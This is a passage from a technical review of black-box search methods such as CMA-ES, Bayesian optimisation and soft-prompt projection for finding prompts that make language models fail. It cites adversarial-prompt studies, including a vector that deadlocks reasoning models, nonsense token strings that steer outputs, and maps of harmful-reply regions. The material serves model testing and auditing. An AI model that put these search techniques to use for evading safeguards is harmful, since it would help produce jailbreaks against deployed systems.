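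If the numbering were completely random, no search could benefit from it. Suppose someone shuffles a vocabulary of V tokens before a search for a one-token prompt, and K of the tokens cause a failure. Whatever the search has learned from the numbers it has tried, each untried number is equally likely to stand for any of the remaining tokens. Every method that never repeats a query therefore needs the same number of queries on average:

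(V + 1)/(K + 1).

If five of 50,000 tokens cause a failure, testing tokens in random order without repeats takes about 8,300 tries on average to find one. CMA-ES can easily do worse, because it narrows its search to a range of numbers that may not include the failing tokens, and it retries numbers it has already tried.

Longer prompts do give a search something to learn, such as that prompts with token 812 in third place tend to score well. This pattern depends only on which token is in that place, not on how close its number is to another token's. A categorical distribution can use the pattern directly by giving each token its own probability. A Gaussian can't favour both token 812 and token 31,400 without also covering the 30,587 tokens between them.

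The margin doesn't help with this. It guarantees a chance of leaving token 812, but once the Gaussian is narrow, the alternatives are almost always tokens 811 and 813. Writing each token number in binary doesn't help either, even though the margin works well on binary variables. Sixteen bits can number 65,536 tokens, but flipping one bit still replaces a token with an arbitrary one.

*Marginal Probability-Based Integer Handling for CMA-ES* (2022), a longer version of the paper that introduced the margin, excludes unordered categories from the margin's intended uses because they may have no meaningful order. It makes an exception for binary variables, where the only possible renumbering swaps 0 and 1.

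### A test with rounded token numbers

Sabbatella, Ponti and colleagues (2023) used rounded token numbers in *A Bayesian approach for prompt optimization in pretrained language models*, but with Bayesian optimisation instead of CMA-ES. They were searching for a string of words that, placed before the input, would help the language model RoBERTa-large classify sentences correctly, not for inputs that would make it fail.

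Each task had a list of candidate text pieces, each made of one or more tokens. The optimiser chose a continuous number for each place in the prompt, and this number was rounded to the nearest position in the list. The statistical model behind the optimiser assumes that nearby points have similar scores, so a good result for entry 5,000 also raises its predictions for entries 4,999 and 5,001, although nothing in the encoding makes those entries similar.

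The method averaged 58.6 points over six tasks, where higher scores are better. Prompts written by hand averaged 54.3, and BDPL, which learns a categorical distribution for each position in the prompt, averaged 61.9. Whether the method fell behind on a task was related to the length of the list.

| Task | Entries in the list | Places in the prompt | Rounded numbers | BDPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 117,056 | 10 | 29.6 | 42.5 |
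| QQP | 61,571 | 25 | 53.8 | 56.4 |
| RTE | 46,992 | 50 | 51.0 | 53.5 |
| MRPC | 7,940 | 50 | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| SST-2 | 3,747 | 50 | 86.2 | 87.6 |
| QNLI | 3,163 | 50 | 52.9 | 53.1 |

The three longest lists have the three largest gaps. On MNLI, which has three possible answers, the method did worse than random guessing. This is what we would expect if the renumbering argument is right, but six tasks are weak evidence, especially since the tasks and prompt lengths also differ. Most of the smaller gaps are no larger than the variation between runs.

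The good results on the short lists don't show that the numbering was useful. Many strings of words may help a classifier a little, in which case trying enough of them at random and keeping the best would also work. Sabbatella and colleagues did not compare their method with random search, or rerun it with the list shuffled to test whether the order mattered. They suspect that the long list caused the poor result on MNLI and suggest replacing the rounded numbers with a better encoding.

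## Do similar texts get similar scores?

Any search that tries variations of its best prompts needs a measure of similarity that places texts with similar scores close together. The order of tokens in a list does not provide such a measure.

### Ruggedness and neutrality

A fitness landscape consists of the scores over a search space and a rule for which candidates are neighbours. It is rugged if neighbours often get very different scores, and neutral if they often get the same score. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025), a paper on automatically generated software tests, identifies both properties as significant influences on whether a search finds the best solution. Ruggedness harms CMA-ES when it hides the overall trend in the scores, and neutrality harms it when the candidates get the same score.

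One way to measure ruggedness is a random walk. The tester scores a prompt, makes a small random change, scores the result, and repeats. If the scores are c(x_1), c(x_2), … and their average is c̄, the autocorrelation at k steps is

ρ(k) = Σ (c(x_t) − c̄)(c(x_(t+k)) − c̄) / Σ (c(x_t) − c̄)².

The top sum runs over all pairs of prompts k steps apart, and the bottom sum runs over all prompts. A value near 1 means prompts k steps apart get similar scores, and a value near 0 means their scores are unrelated.

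The semivariogram, which comes from geology, needs no walk, only a set of scored prompts and the distances between them:

γ(d) = ½ × the average of (c(x_i) − c(x_j))² over all pairs a distance d apart.

The variogram usually rises with distance and levels off where scores are no longer related. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) preferred it to autocorrelation because their prompts formed clusters with different typical scores. Autocorrelation compares every score with one overall average, which produces misleading negative correlations in such data.

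Neutrality is the share of steps on the walk that leave the score unchanged, or changed by less than some small tolerance.

In this example, a model fails when its reply reaches the length limit, and the score is the fraction of that limit left unused. Each prompt below differs from the previous one by one word, and the scores are invented.

| Step | Prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Describe a river. | 0.9 |
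| 2 | Describe a long river. | 0.8 |
| 3 | Describe a very long river. | 0.8 |
| 4 | Describe every very long river. | 0.3 |
| 5 | Describe every very long river fully. | 0.2 |

The average score is 0.6, and the scores differ from it by 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, −0.3 and −0.4. The squares of these differences add up to 0.42, and the products of neighbouring differences add up to 0.16, so the autocorrelation at one step is ρ(1) = 0.16/0.42 = 0.38. At two steps it is −0.19. The semivariance is 0.034 for prompts one edit apart, 0.103 at two edits and 0.18 at three. One of the four steps leaves the score unchanged, so the neutrality is 25%.

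If the same prompts had scored 0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.8, ρ(1) would be −0.76 and the semivariance at one edit would be 0.169, five times as high. The first set of scores could help guide a search that made one-word changes, but the second would mislead it.

### Three distances between texts

Edit distance counts how many words, tokens or characters have to change to turn one text into another. Distance in token embeddings compares the vectors a model assigns to individual tokens. Distance in meaning compares whole texts, usually by using a separate model to turn each one into a single vector. The cosine distance between two such vectors is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

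A black-box tester can compute only edit distance and distance in meaning.

These distances can differ widely for the same pair of texts. "The nurse can now leave" and "The nurse cannot leave" are two character edits apart but have opposite meanings, while two paraphrases may share almost no words. A score could therefore be smooth under one distance and rugged under another.

### Small edits

Evidence suggests that texts a small edit distance apart can get quite different scores. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as separators and spacing, and measured Llama-2-7B's accuracy on 31 tasks. A single formatting change shifted accuracy by at least 5 percentage points 24% of the time, or 11% of the time when they instead took the model's answer to be the option it gave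 the highest probability.

They also looked at chains of three formats, each one change away from the last, and counted how often accuracy rose twice or fell twice in a row. This happened in 32.4% of chains on multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% on the others. These results are at the level of chance, since three unrelated scores would rise twice or fall twice 33.3% of the time. Even a very smooth landscape would reach only about 50%, because if every change added or subtracted its own fixed amount, two changes would move accuracy in the same direction about half the time.

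Formatting hardly affects what a prompt means, so these results show that scores can vary sharply between texts with almost the same meaning. They don't show whether changes in meaning affect scores more predictably.

### Changes in meaning

Zhu and colleagues measured this while searching for instructions that would make the model DeepSeek-V3.1 more accurate. They turned each prompt into a vector with an OpenAI embedding model, computed the semivariogram of the accuracies, and fitted the curve

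γ(d) = g_0 + g_1(1 − e^(−d/a)).

Here g_0 is the part of the variation that remains at distance zero, which is mostly noise, and g_1 is the part that depends on distance. The range a sets how quickly the correlation e^(−d/a) falls as the distance d grows.

| Task | Prompts | Range a | Correlation at distance 0.1 | Correlation at distance 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiNER (labelling terms in financial texts) | 96 | 0.663 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
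| Formula (working with financial formulas) | 85 | 0.174 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| AppWorld (carrying out tasks in apps) | 58 | 0.180 | 0.57 | 0.19 |

The fitted correlation is still 0.37 at d = a, although Zhu and colleagues describe this range as the distance at which accuracies become effectively uncorrelated. But the correlations leave out g_0, so the accuracies a search observes are less closely related than the table indicates.

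Suppose prompt A scores better than an unrelated prompt B, and the tester tries a neighbour of each. If the scores are roughly Gaussian, A's neighbour scores better than B's with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π. At distance 0.1, this probability is 83% on FiNER and 69% on Formula. At distance 0.3, it falls to 72% on FiNER and 56% on Formula, the latter little better than chance. A search on Formula or AppWorld would have to stay close to its good prompts for their scores to help much in choosing new ones.

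The real landscapes are probably more rugged than this because of how the prompts were chosen. Each search kept only its two best prompts at any time, and Zhu and colleagues analysed only prompts that had been in this top pair. Their settings allowed up to 270 candidates per task, so most are missing from the analysis. In the river example, "Describe every very long river briefly" is one edit from each of the last two prompts and might score 0.9. A search for long replies would discard it, so an analysis of the surviving prompts would miss this drop in effect. Including it would raise the semivariance at one edit from 0.034 to 0.093. Prompts that survive in the same search also tend to share wording and have similar accuracy because one came from the other.

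*Characterizing Fitness Landscape Structures in Prompt Engineering* (Hintze, 2025) avoided this bias by collecting prompts without regard to their scores. The prompts asked Llama 3.2 to find errors in short statements. In one set, a fixed sentence told the model which kinds of error to look for, and the prompts covered all 1,024 combinations of ten kinds. The correlation between scores in this set fell smoothly as prompts grew further apart in meaning, but it was below 0.2 even for the closest prompts.

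For a second set of 1,000 prompts, Hintze used an algorithm that favours prompts unlike those it already has. In this set, the correlation was low at short distances, peaked at about 0.6 near a cosine distance of 0.3, then fell. Hintze concludes that small changes in wording mostly add noise and that larger jumps are more predictable.

Hintze supports this with simulated searches that started from the worst prompts and moved at random to others within a maximum distance. In the varied set, the best accuracy found stayed near 0.09 with short steps and reached 0.54 once steps of 0.4 to 0.5 were allowed. But the algorithm had deliberately spread these prompts out, and the closest two were 0.102 apart. With a short maximum step, many searches had no other prompt within range, so they would have failed even if similar prompts had similar scores. The low correlation at short distances may also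 be based on few pairs.

Both studies measured how well a model does a task. They suggest that a text's meaning helps predict its score, but how much it helps depends on the task, and texts only a short distance apart in meaning can have unrelated scores.

### Token embeddings and the manifold test

A manifold is a shape that, up close, looks like flat space of a fixed dimension. The surface of a ball, for example, is a two-dimensional manifold. Researchers often assume that a network's data lie near a gently curved manifold. If token embeddings lay near one, a search could move along the surface from one token to the next, and a direction that helped near one token would probably help near its neighbours.

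Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, tested whether token embeddings lie on a smooth surface, or manifold, by counting the tokens within a radius r of a given token. On a smooth surface of dimension D, the count grows in proportion to r^D, so doubling the radius quadruples the count on a flat sheet and multiplies it by eight in a solid block. On a log-log plot, the count follows a straight line with slope D. If the slope changes significantly as the radius grows, the test rejects the manifold hypothesis at that token.

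They also tested a looser hypothesis, called a fiber bundle, which allows the slope to fall and is rejected only if the slope rises. The slope falls for a thick sheet of paper, for example, because the sheet is solid at small scales and flat at large ones.

| Model | Tokens | Tokens rejecting a manifold | Median dimension at small radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 389 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 4,096 |
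| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 48 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 108 |

The looser hypothesis was also rejected for some tokens in every model except Pythia. Many of the irregular tokens were word fragments or could only begin a word.

The test rejected the manifold hypothesis for about one token in a thousand. Its significance level is also one in a thousand, so without a correction for the number of tokens tested, chance alone could produce counts of this size. Robinson and colleagues report p-values that account for multiple testing, and the smallest, between 5 × 10⁻⁹ and 3 × 10⁻⁷, are too low to be chance with or without that correction. One irregular token is enough to show that the set is not a gently curved manifold. The number of irregular tokens is less certain, and a token that passes the test may still have irregular surroundings.

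The varying dimension is perhaps the bigger problem for CMA-ES. In Mistral, a quarter of tokens have an estimated dimension of 9 or less at small radii, and another quarter have 220 or more. A covariance matrix C that fits the surroundings of one token may therefore fit those of another poorly.

A model can process any vector, including those between tokens, and its output and the score may still change smoothly across all of them. The irregularity is in where the real tokens lie, so it matters most when a tester has to turn a vector back into text, which can destroy the vector's effect. Robinson and colleagues expect prompts with irregular tokens to produce less stable replies. They prove that irregularities can carry through to a model's output under certain conditions, but leave experiments on replies to future work.

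### Programs and piano fingerings

Two studies of other discrete problems show how much the choice of neighbours matters, although neither measures prompts that cause failures.

Iman, Wei and Ahn (2026), in *Diagnosing Optimizer-Landscape Interaction via Representation in Subset Selection Multitasking*, searched for comfortable fingerings for piano music. They sampled continuous vectors and decoded them into fingerings using five encodings. On random walks with small steps, the score's autocorrelation from one step to the next was above 0.90 for every encoding. This is partly because the score averages difficulty over a whole passage, so changing one finger has little effect on it. In a prompt, however, adding the single word "not" can reverse the meaning.

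The encodings differed much more in neutrality, and CMA-ES did better on single pieces when neutrality was higher, even though plateaus from rounding can stall the algorithm. But the most neutral encoding also gave each finger its own number and picked the fingers with the highest numbers, while the simplest encoding put all possible sets of fingers in a fixed order, much like a list of tokens. The benefit may have come from giving each option its own number rather than from the plateaus. A correlation across five encodings can't show which was responsible.

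Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search*, studied programs that language models wrote and repeatedly revised, using six tasks and six models. There is no agreed way to measure the distance between programs, so they treated two programs as neighbours if a model had produced one from the other. They found rugged landscapes with many local optima, especially for routing and packing problems. They based this on plots of the scores and did not compute autocorrelation. Their definition of a neighbour would also suit prompts that a language model rewrites, but it makes the landscape depend on which model does the rewriting.

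### Scores for failure

No one appears to have published measurements of autocorrelation, semivariograms or neutrality for failure scores across texts. The closest results are the maps in *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which used MAP-Elites to fill a 25-by-25 grid. The grid's axes were two traits of a prompt's wording, as rated by a language model, and other models judged how harmful the replies were.

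The maps differed greatly between models. For Llama-3-8B, 94% of the filled cells counted as failures, forming a nearly continuous plateau. GPT-OSS-20B had a patchwork of failing and safe cells. For GPT-5-Mini, no cell crossed the failure threshold, and most scores were close together just below it. These scores would give a search little guidance on GPT-5-Mini, and failures are so common on Llama-3-8B that a search would hardly be needed.

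Munshi and colleagues conclude that failures form continuous regions, but each cell shows only the worst reply found there. A cell with one harmful reply and fifty harmless ones looks the same as a cell where every reply is harmful, which hides ruggedness within cells. A cell may also look safe because it had fewer tries. Munshi and colleagues also say their smoothness claims do not apply to edit distance.

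Toy models give another reason to expect plateaus. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) tested models that predict sequences of zeros and ones, scoring every possible prompt up to a given length. It found many prompts that scored almost the same as the best one, too close for a noisy judge to rank.

Before choosing a search method, a tester can measure how much a model's scores change as prompts become less similar. With 100 starting prompts, scoring each one twice and adding one variation at each of four distances takes 600 queries. The repeated scores show how much a score changes through noise alone. If a prompt and its closest variation differ in score as much as two unrelated prompts do, changes of that size can't guide a search. Some of the starting prompts should be near misses that almost cause a failure, because ordinary prompts may all get the same score if the model handles them safely.

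## Can a vector be searched and then turned into text?

A language model can process vectors that lie between its token embeddings, so CMA-ES could search over vectors without token numbers or rounding. The problem is turning those vectors into text that somebody could type. A tester can skip this step and send the model the vectors themselves, replace each vector with the closest token, or have another language model write a text from the vector.

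### Sending the vectors themselves

*Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2022) uses CMA-ES to search for soft prompts, which are sequences of freely chosen vectors that a model reads in place of token embeddings. The goal was to make RoBERTa-large classify texts more accurately, but a tester could run the same search with a failure score.

The soft prompt had 50 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, or 51,200 numbers in total. Sun and colleagues searched over only 500 numbers, z, and computed the soft prompt p from them:

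p = p_0 + Az.

The starting point p_0 consists of the embeddings of 50 random tokens. A is a 51,200-by-500 table of random numbers that stays fixed during the search. All candidates therefore lie in a random 500-dimensional slice, or subspace, of the full space.

It may seem unlikely that a random slice would contain a good prompt. But suppose a score depends on three numbers only through the difference p_1 − p_2. Almost any straight line through the three-dimensional space passes through every possible value of that difference, so a search along one random line can reach the best score. More generally, if the score depends only on k combinations of the numbers in p, written u = Bp, then

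u = Bp_0 + (BA)z.

When z has at least k numbers and no limits on their size, a random A almost certainly lets z produce every possible u.

The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest number of parameters needed for satisfactory results. Earlier researchers had trained RoBERTa by adjusting only a few hundred numbers, randomly projected onto all its weights, and reached 90% of the performance of ordinary training. Sun and colleagues therefore expected a few hundred numbers to be enough for a soft prompt too. They note that the intrinsic dimension of a real model is only approximate, because the remaining directions still have small effects.

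This evidence comes from searches for prompts that improve accuracy, which many different prompts can do. A rare failure may need a much more specific vector, which a random slice can miss. The tester would then have to draw a new A and restart the search.

Each search made 8,000 calls to the model, or 400 generations of 20 candidates. Each call tested one soft prompt on the whole training set of 16 examples per class, so a task with two classes used 32 queries per call and 256,000 in total. On a set of film reviews, the search took about ten minutes on one graphics card. The table shows the average score over seven tasks.

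| Method | Ordinary start | Pre-trained start on three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by hand | 62.6 | |
| Soft prompt trained with gradients | 63.5 | 74.4 |
| Soft prompt found by CMA-ES | 73.0 | 83.9 |
| Training the whole model | 78.9 | |

Sun and colleagues state in their abstract that Black-Box Tuning beats training the whole model, but on average it does so only when p_0 is pre-trained. For the three tasks that compare two sentences, they first trained p_0 on a large public dataset of sentence pairs, which raised accuracy on one task from 46.6% to 83.8%. They did not give the fully trained model this extra training.

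CMA-ES learned very little about the shape of the landscape in these runs. Under Hansen's default formulas, 400 generations in 500 dimensions replace only about 1.6% of the starting covariance matrix. As in the image experiments, most of the improvement must have come from the averaging and the step size, though here the random slice must have helped too.

Searches that scored candidates by accuracy did significantly worse than searches that used a graded loss computed from the model's output probabilities. With 128 training sentences, accuracy can take only 129 values, so many candidates tie.

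This method requires a service that accepts vectors and returns output probabilities. Kharrat, Fourati and Canini (2024), in *ACING*, call Black-Box Tuning a grey-box method and note that it doesn't work with services that take only text. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, accepts vectors if the operator turns this on. Its documentation warns operators to do so only for trusted users, because vectors of the wrong shape can crash the program. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* guide also requires access to the model's embedding layer or a compatible one.

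Anyone who runs vLLM on their own machine has the weights and could use gradients, which converged faster than CMA-ES in Sun and colleagues' tests. CMA-ES is therefore most useful to an outside auditor when the operator accepts vectors but keeps the weights private.

Later work still aims to improve task performance. *SecP-Tuning* (2025) uses CMA-ES to tune prompts while protecting private data, and *CBP-Tuning* (2025) proposes a two-stage method to get around the constraints of Black-Box Tuning. *SharpZO* (2025), which works with models that handle both images and text, uses CMA-ES only as a warm-up before a second stage that estimates gradients. It also changes the score to favour flat regions, where small changes to the vector do little harm. *Projection-Free Evolution Strategies for Continuous Prompt Search* (2026) omits the random projection.

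If a soft prompt made a model fail, that would be weak evidence that text could do the same. It would show that the model can produce the bad output, but users can't type vectors, and there may be no text with the same effect.

### Replacing each vector with its nearest token

Nearest-token projection turns a vector into text by choosing the token whose embedding is closest. This divides the space into cells, one per token, and every vector in a cell becomes the same token. Moving a vector therefore changes the token only if the vector crosses into another cell, which can happen with even a tiny move.

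Cells behave strangely in high dimensions. Suppose a vector starts exactly on its token's embedding, and 50,000 other tokens all lie at distance D from it. The border with each of them is at D/2. If CMA-ES adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every number, the part of the move that points towards a given token also has standard deviation σ, whatever the dimension. The vector therefore ends up closer to that token with the probability that a standard Gaussian number exceeds D/(2σ). Multiplying by 50,000 gives the average number of tokens that are now closer than the original:

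| σ | Tokens now closer, on average | Typical length of the move in 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| D/12 | 0.00005 | 5.3D |
| D/10 | 0.014 | 6.4D |
| D/8 | 1.6 | 8D |
| D/6 | 67 | 10.7D |
| D/4 | 1,100 | 16D |

At σ = D/10, the vector typically moves more than six times the distance between tokens, yet it still projects to the same token at least 98% of the time. At σ = D/6, dozens of tokens are closer to the vector than the original is, and which one is closest is random. The search therefore goes from almost no token changes to almost arbitrary ones when σ less than doubles. The spacing between real embeddings varies, which makes the transition more gradual, but a search that relies on small improvements still has only a narrow range of useful σ values.

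The margin that keeps integer variables from getting stuck doesn't carry over directly to tokens, because it uses a threshold in each coordinate, while the borders between tokens depend on all the coordinates together.

A cell can also contain vectors with very different effects. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained soft prompts to solve a classification task while staying close to the embeddings of an unrelated text. They used five tasks and 62 texts, including instructions for other tasks and random sentences. For GPT-2 Large, the soft prompts typically projected back to at least 94% of the chosen text, with a relative accuracy loss of about 2% or less. One soft prompt projected to a line of code with a couple of words changed, and still classified the sentiment of film reviews about as well as an unrestricted soft prompt.

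Soft prompts that projected to a correct description of the task were no better than those that projected to irrelevant text. The effect was also stronger in larger models, with a relative loss of 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% for the largest. Khashabi and colleagues explain that the soft prompt's position means every layer of the network processes it, so even small differences between vectors can have large effects on the output. A vector's good score is therefore a poor guide to its nearest token's score.

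### Projecting at the end

*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of a vector's effect survives projection to the nearest token. The researchers used gradients, not CMA-ES, to train a single vector that makes a reasoning model keep generating text. When they placed it before each of 50 maths questions, the model reached the 4,000-token limit on all 50, compared with one without the vector. After projection, the loss typically returned to its level before training.

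They tried several remedies:

- They blended two separately trained vectors in varying proportions. The loss was low near both ends of the line between them, but after projection it was high everywhere, including at the ends.
- They added noise during training, so that the vector would tolerate larger changes. Training still worked with a standard deviation of 0.2, ten times that of the numbers in the model's embeddings, but the effect still disappeared after projection.
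- They projected the vector every 300 training steps and then continued. The loss jumped each time, and the jumps did not get smaller.
- They measured closeness in other ways and reduced the number of dimensions before projecting, which didn't help either.

Surprisingly, a vector can tolerate this much noise and still stop working after projection. In 4,096 dimensions, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 has a length of about 12.8, roughly ten times the 1.3 of a typical token embedding. Random noise may mostly affect directions that don't matter, while projection removes the part of the vector that produces the effect. The vector may also have grown so long during training that the noise was relatively small, which would have taken it even further from any token.

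These experiments leave open whether any single token could have had the same effect. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied a problem where the right text certainly exists. They took the internal vectors GPT-2 computes for a ten-token text and tried to recover the text one token at a time. For each position, they used gradients to find an input vector that produced the same internal vector, then tested the tokens closest to that input vector and kept the first one that matched.

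Some positions converged in the continuous space but still ended with the wrong token. With 1,000 optimisation steps and up to 2,000 candidate tokens per position, the method recovered 67% of the texts completely. Doubling the steps raised this to about 84%, and testing up to 10,000 candidates as well, a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, raised it to 97.5%. The right token was usually near the top of the list but not first. Most errors were common function words, whose embeddings lie close to many others.

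In a comparison, an earlier method that tests a real token at every optimisation step recovered all of the texts and was 27 to 47 times as fast. Waiting until the end to choose a token was therefore the main weakness.

A black-box tester could also try more than one nearby token, but this would take many queries. Słowikowski and Majewski knew the target, so they could tell when a token matched it, but a tester looking for failures has to query the model for each replacement. Testing 2,000 candidates for each of 20 positions takes 40,000 queries, and there may be no failure among them.

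### Projecting before every query

In *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models*, Maus, Wong and colleagues (2023) projected each candidate vector to tokens before running the model. Every score therefore belongs to a real prompt, and the best candidate keeps its score when it is turned into text. The embeddings can come from a different model than the one under test, so the method works with a service that accepts only text. For the language model Vicuna-13B, they searched for six tokens using 128-number embeddings from a small public model, a search in 768 dimensions.

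The study used two search methods, TuRBO and Square Attack, neither of them CMA-ES. TuRBO is a form of Bayesian optimisation that searches a box around the best point so far, enlarging the box after repeated successes and shrinking it after repeated failures. Square Attack, developed for images, randomly changes about a tenth of the vector's numbers at a time and keeps the best result.

One test searched for four-token prompts that make the image generator Stable Diffusion draw a particular kind of object. It covered 400 kinds of object and allowed up to 5,000 prompts per search. A search succeeded if it found a prompt for which most of the images showed the right object. TuRBO succeeded in 18.5% of cases and Square Attack in 1.5%.

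TuRBO was allowed to use the name of the object, so the task would not have been hard for a person. Yet its best prompt beat both the bare name and "a picture of a" followed by the name in only 37% of cases. The search could easily have missed the name because the name's embedding is one point among roughly 50,000, and tokens with nearby embeddings don't necessarily produce similar pictures.

The method could still find prompts that a person would be unlikely to try. When Maus and colleagues banned words related to the object, TuRBO succeeded for seven of 12 objects, though they had chosen all 12 from its earlier successes. One of its prompts, "louisiana argon hilton deta", produced pictures of lizards.

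Researchers searched for tokens to put before an ordinary request to Vicuna, using a score that rewarded improbable replies. The search often raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, by a factor of ten. With one set of tokens, a request to explain a Python feature produced irrelevant replies in German. This is the closest published example of a vector search for failure prompts, and it found real failures with text-only access.

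CMA-ES could replace TuRBO here, with projection doing what rounding does for integer variables. It would face the same plateaus, but in hundreds of dimensions and without the margin that keeps the search moving.

### Having a language model write the text

Another option is to give the vector to a second language model, the writer, and send the text it produces to the model under test. The tester runs the writer, so the writer can be an open model that accepts vectors, while the model under test only has to accept text. The writer also produces ordinary sentences instead of strings of unrelated tokens.

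Kharrat and colleagues used this approach to find better instructions for ChatGPT. In their method, ACING, a search algorithm chooses a short list of numbers, and a fixed random matrix turns it into a soft prompt. The writer model, Vicuna-13B, takes the soft prompt and a few examples of the task as input and generates an instruction. ChatGPT then uses the instruction to answer a set of test questions, and the search algorithm receives its average score.

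Lists of 10 or 20 numbers worked consistently well, and CMA-ES can handle that many. ACING uses reinforcement learning instead, but it also samples from a Gaussian, with a separate variance for each number. It adds two small neural networks that learn to predict the score, which helps when evaluations are scarce.

ACING tested 165 instructions per task. On the 23 hardest tasks, its median score was 0.69, against 0.59 for the best rival, InstructZero, which chooses the soft prompt by Bayesian optimisation. Many runs reached their best score within 60 to 80 instructions, and some within 10 to 20. This suggests good instructions are fairly common among the texts the writer model produces. Kharrat and colleagues also note that random search sometimes finds good ones.

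InstructZero did worse on a harder target. *Searching for Optimal Solutions with LLMs via Bayesian Optimization* (Agarwal, Arivazhagan and colleagues, 2025) tested it on a game in which the player guesses a hidden word and each guess is scored by its similarity to that word. InstructZero found the word in 4% of games, or 8% when the model that turns the vector into text sampled its tokens at random. Repeatedly asking the same model for guesses found it in 14%. The game is harder than finding an instruction that tells a model to translate a word, because many such instructions work but only one word wins. Searching for a rare failure is probably more like the word game.

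### When different vectors give the same text

A decoder that always picks the most probable token turns many vectors into the same text. Suppose it gives "list" a probability of 0.62 and "name" a probability of 0.21. If a small change to the vector shifts these to 0.55 and 0.28, the decoder still outputs "list". As long as the most probable token stays the same at every position, the text and its score don't change, apart from any randomness in the score caused by the model under test.

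When a change to the vector alters a token, all the later tokens can change too, because each token depends on the ones before it. The vector space is therefore again divided into cells with sudden jumps between them, but now all the vectors in a cell produce the same whole text. A tester can save queries by storing each text's score and reusing it, but CMA-ES still can't rank candidates that produce the same text, because their scores are tied.

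Sampling tokens at random when generating the text breaks some of these ties, but the same vector then produces different texts on different runs. This adds noise to the score, and the tester has to keep the text itself, because the vector alone may not reproduce the failure.

*Localized Zeroth-Order Prompt Optimization* (Hu, Shu and colleagues, 2024) avoids repeated texts by generating a pool of different prompts before the search. Its method, ZOPO, represents each prompt as one vector. It uses earlier scores to estimate which direction leads to better prompts, steps in that direction, and moves to the nearest prompt in the pool.

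This kind of search can't find a prompt outside the pool. To catch a failure that occurs once in 10,000 prompts, the tester needs a pool as large as a random sample would be, about 30,000 prompts. Building a pool that large makes sense if writing a prompt takes far fewer resources than running the model under test. If the two take about the same, the tester might as well run every prompt as it is written.

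Agarwal and colleagues' method, Bayesian-OPRO, has a language model write new texts instead of choosing from a fixed pool. It proposes a point in a space of text embeddings, finds the earlier texts closest to that point, and shows them to the model. It then computes where the model's new texts lie in that space and records their scores there. With the same language model that InstructZero used, it found the hidden word in 67% to 77% of games.

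Bayesian optimisation can use a score from any point, even one it didn't propose, whereas CMA-ES needs candidates sampled from its own Gaussian. A tester could assign each score to the point CMA-ES proposed, but the score is misleading if the embedding of the writer's text is far from that point.

Bayesian-OPRO also depends on similar embeddings having similar scores. On a set of programming puzzles, it did worse than showing the language model the best programs found so far. Agarwal and colleagues found that programs with nearly identical embeddings often had very different scores. Changing a single comparison sign can make a program wrong while hardly affecting its embedding.

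### What the writer cannot produce

In ACING, the soft prompt always lies in a subspace of 10 or 20 dimensions, and the accompanying examples steer the writer model toward producing an instruction. Many texts can't be produced from any vector in that subspace. One example is a strange string like the one that produced lizards, which a model trained on ordinary writing would almost never generate. The writer model may also refuse to write some harmful requests, or write badly in a language that the model under test handles well.

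If the only texts that cause a failure are ones this writer can't produce with these examples and this slice, more queries won't find them. A search that finds nothing is therefore evidence only about the texts the writer can produce under those conditions.

The choice of writer affects what the search can find. Hu and colleagues had Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT each write 300 instructions for several tasks, and ChatGPT's instructions generally scored better. ACING's median accuracy rose by eight points when Kharrat and colleagues replaced Vicuna-13B with WizardLM, another open model of the same size. Repeating a search with several writers would be sensible for failure testing, especially since a model that writes clear instructions well may be bad at writing the confusing prompts that cause failures.

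### Searching the settings of a test

A tester can also leave out the soft prompt and search over values with a clear meaning. For an airline's chatbot, the template could be "My bag measures a by b by c centimetres and weighs w kilograms. Can I take it on board?" The search then covers only four numbers, and the airline's rules determine the right answer. If the chatbot returns probabilities, the score can be the probability of the right answer.

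Searching over the numbers in a template is much closer to searching over a driving scenario than over tokens. Bag weights of 7.8 and 8.2 kilograms have a meaningful average, and CMA-ES needs only eight candidates per generation in four dimensions. The score can still jump, for instance when a number gains a digit and splits into different tokens, but it probably follows a trend across larger changes. However, the search finds only failures that fit the template. If a chatbot gets the size rules right but answers wrongly whenever the passenger mentions a violin, the search would miss that failure.

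More varied tests need settings for topic and style, which are usually categories. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) describes each test by features of its content, its style and any perturbations to the text, each with a fixed set of options. An evolutionary algorithm then searches for combinations that cause failures. On three question-answering systems, it found an average of 2.5 times, and up to 4.3 times, as many failures as existing methods.

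A larger study, *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, September 2026), reports more than a million tests on five systems, covering safety, in-car navigation and the control of vehicle functions. Searches guided by a score found substantially more failures than random sampling in nearly all of the 18 configurations. Versions that also rewarded variety found fewer failures, but of more kinds.

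These are the strongest results for finding failures by searching over something simpler than the text itself. They come from searching discrete options with an evolutionary algorithm that does not sample from a Gaussian. No one appears to have published a CMA-ES search for failures through a text generator, although CMA-ES would be well suited to a template with a few continuous settings.

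## What can replace the Gaussian when the choices are tokens?

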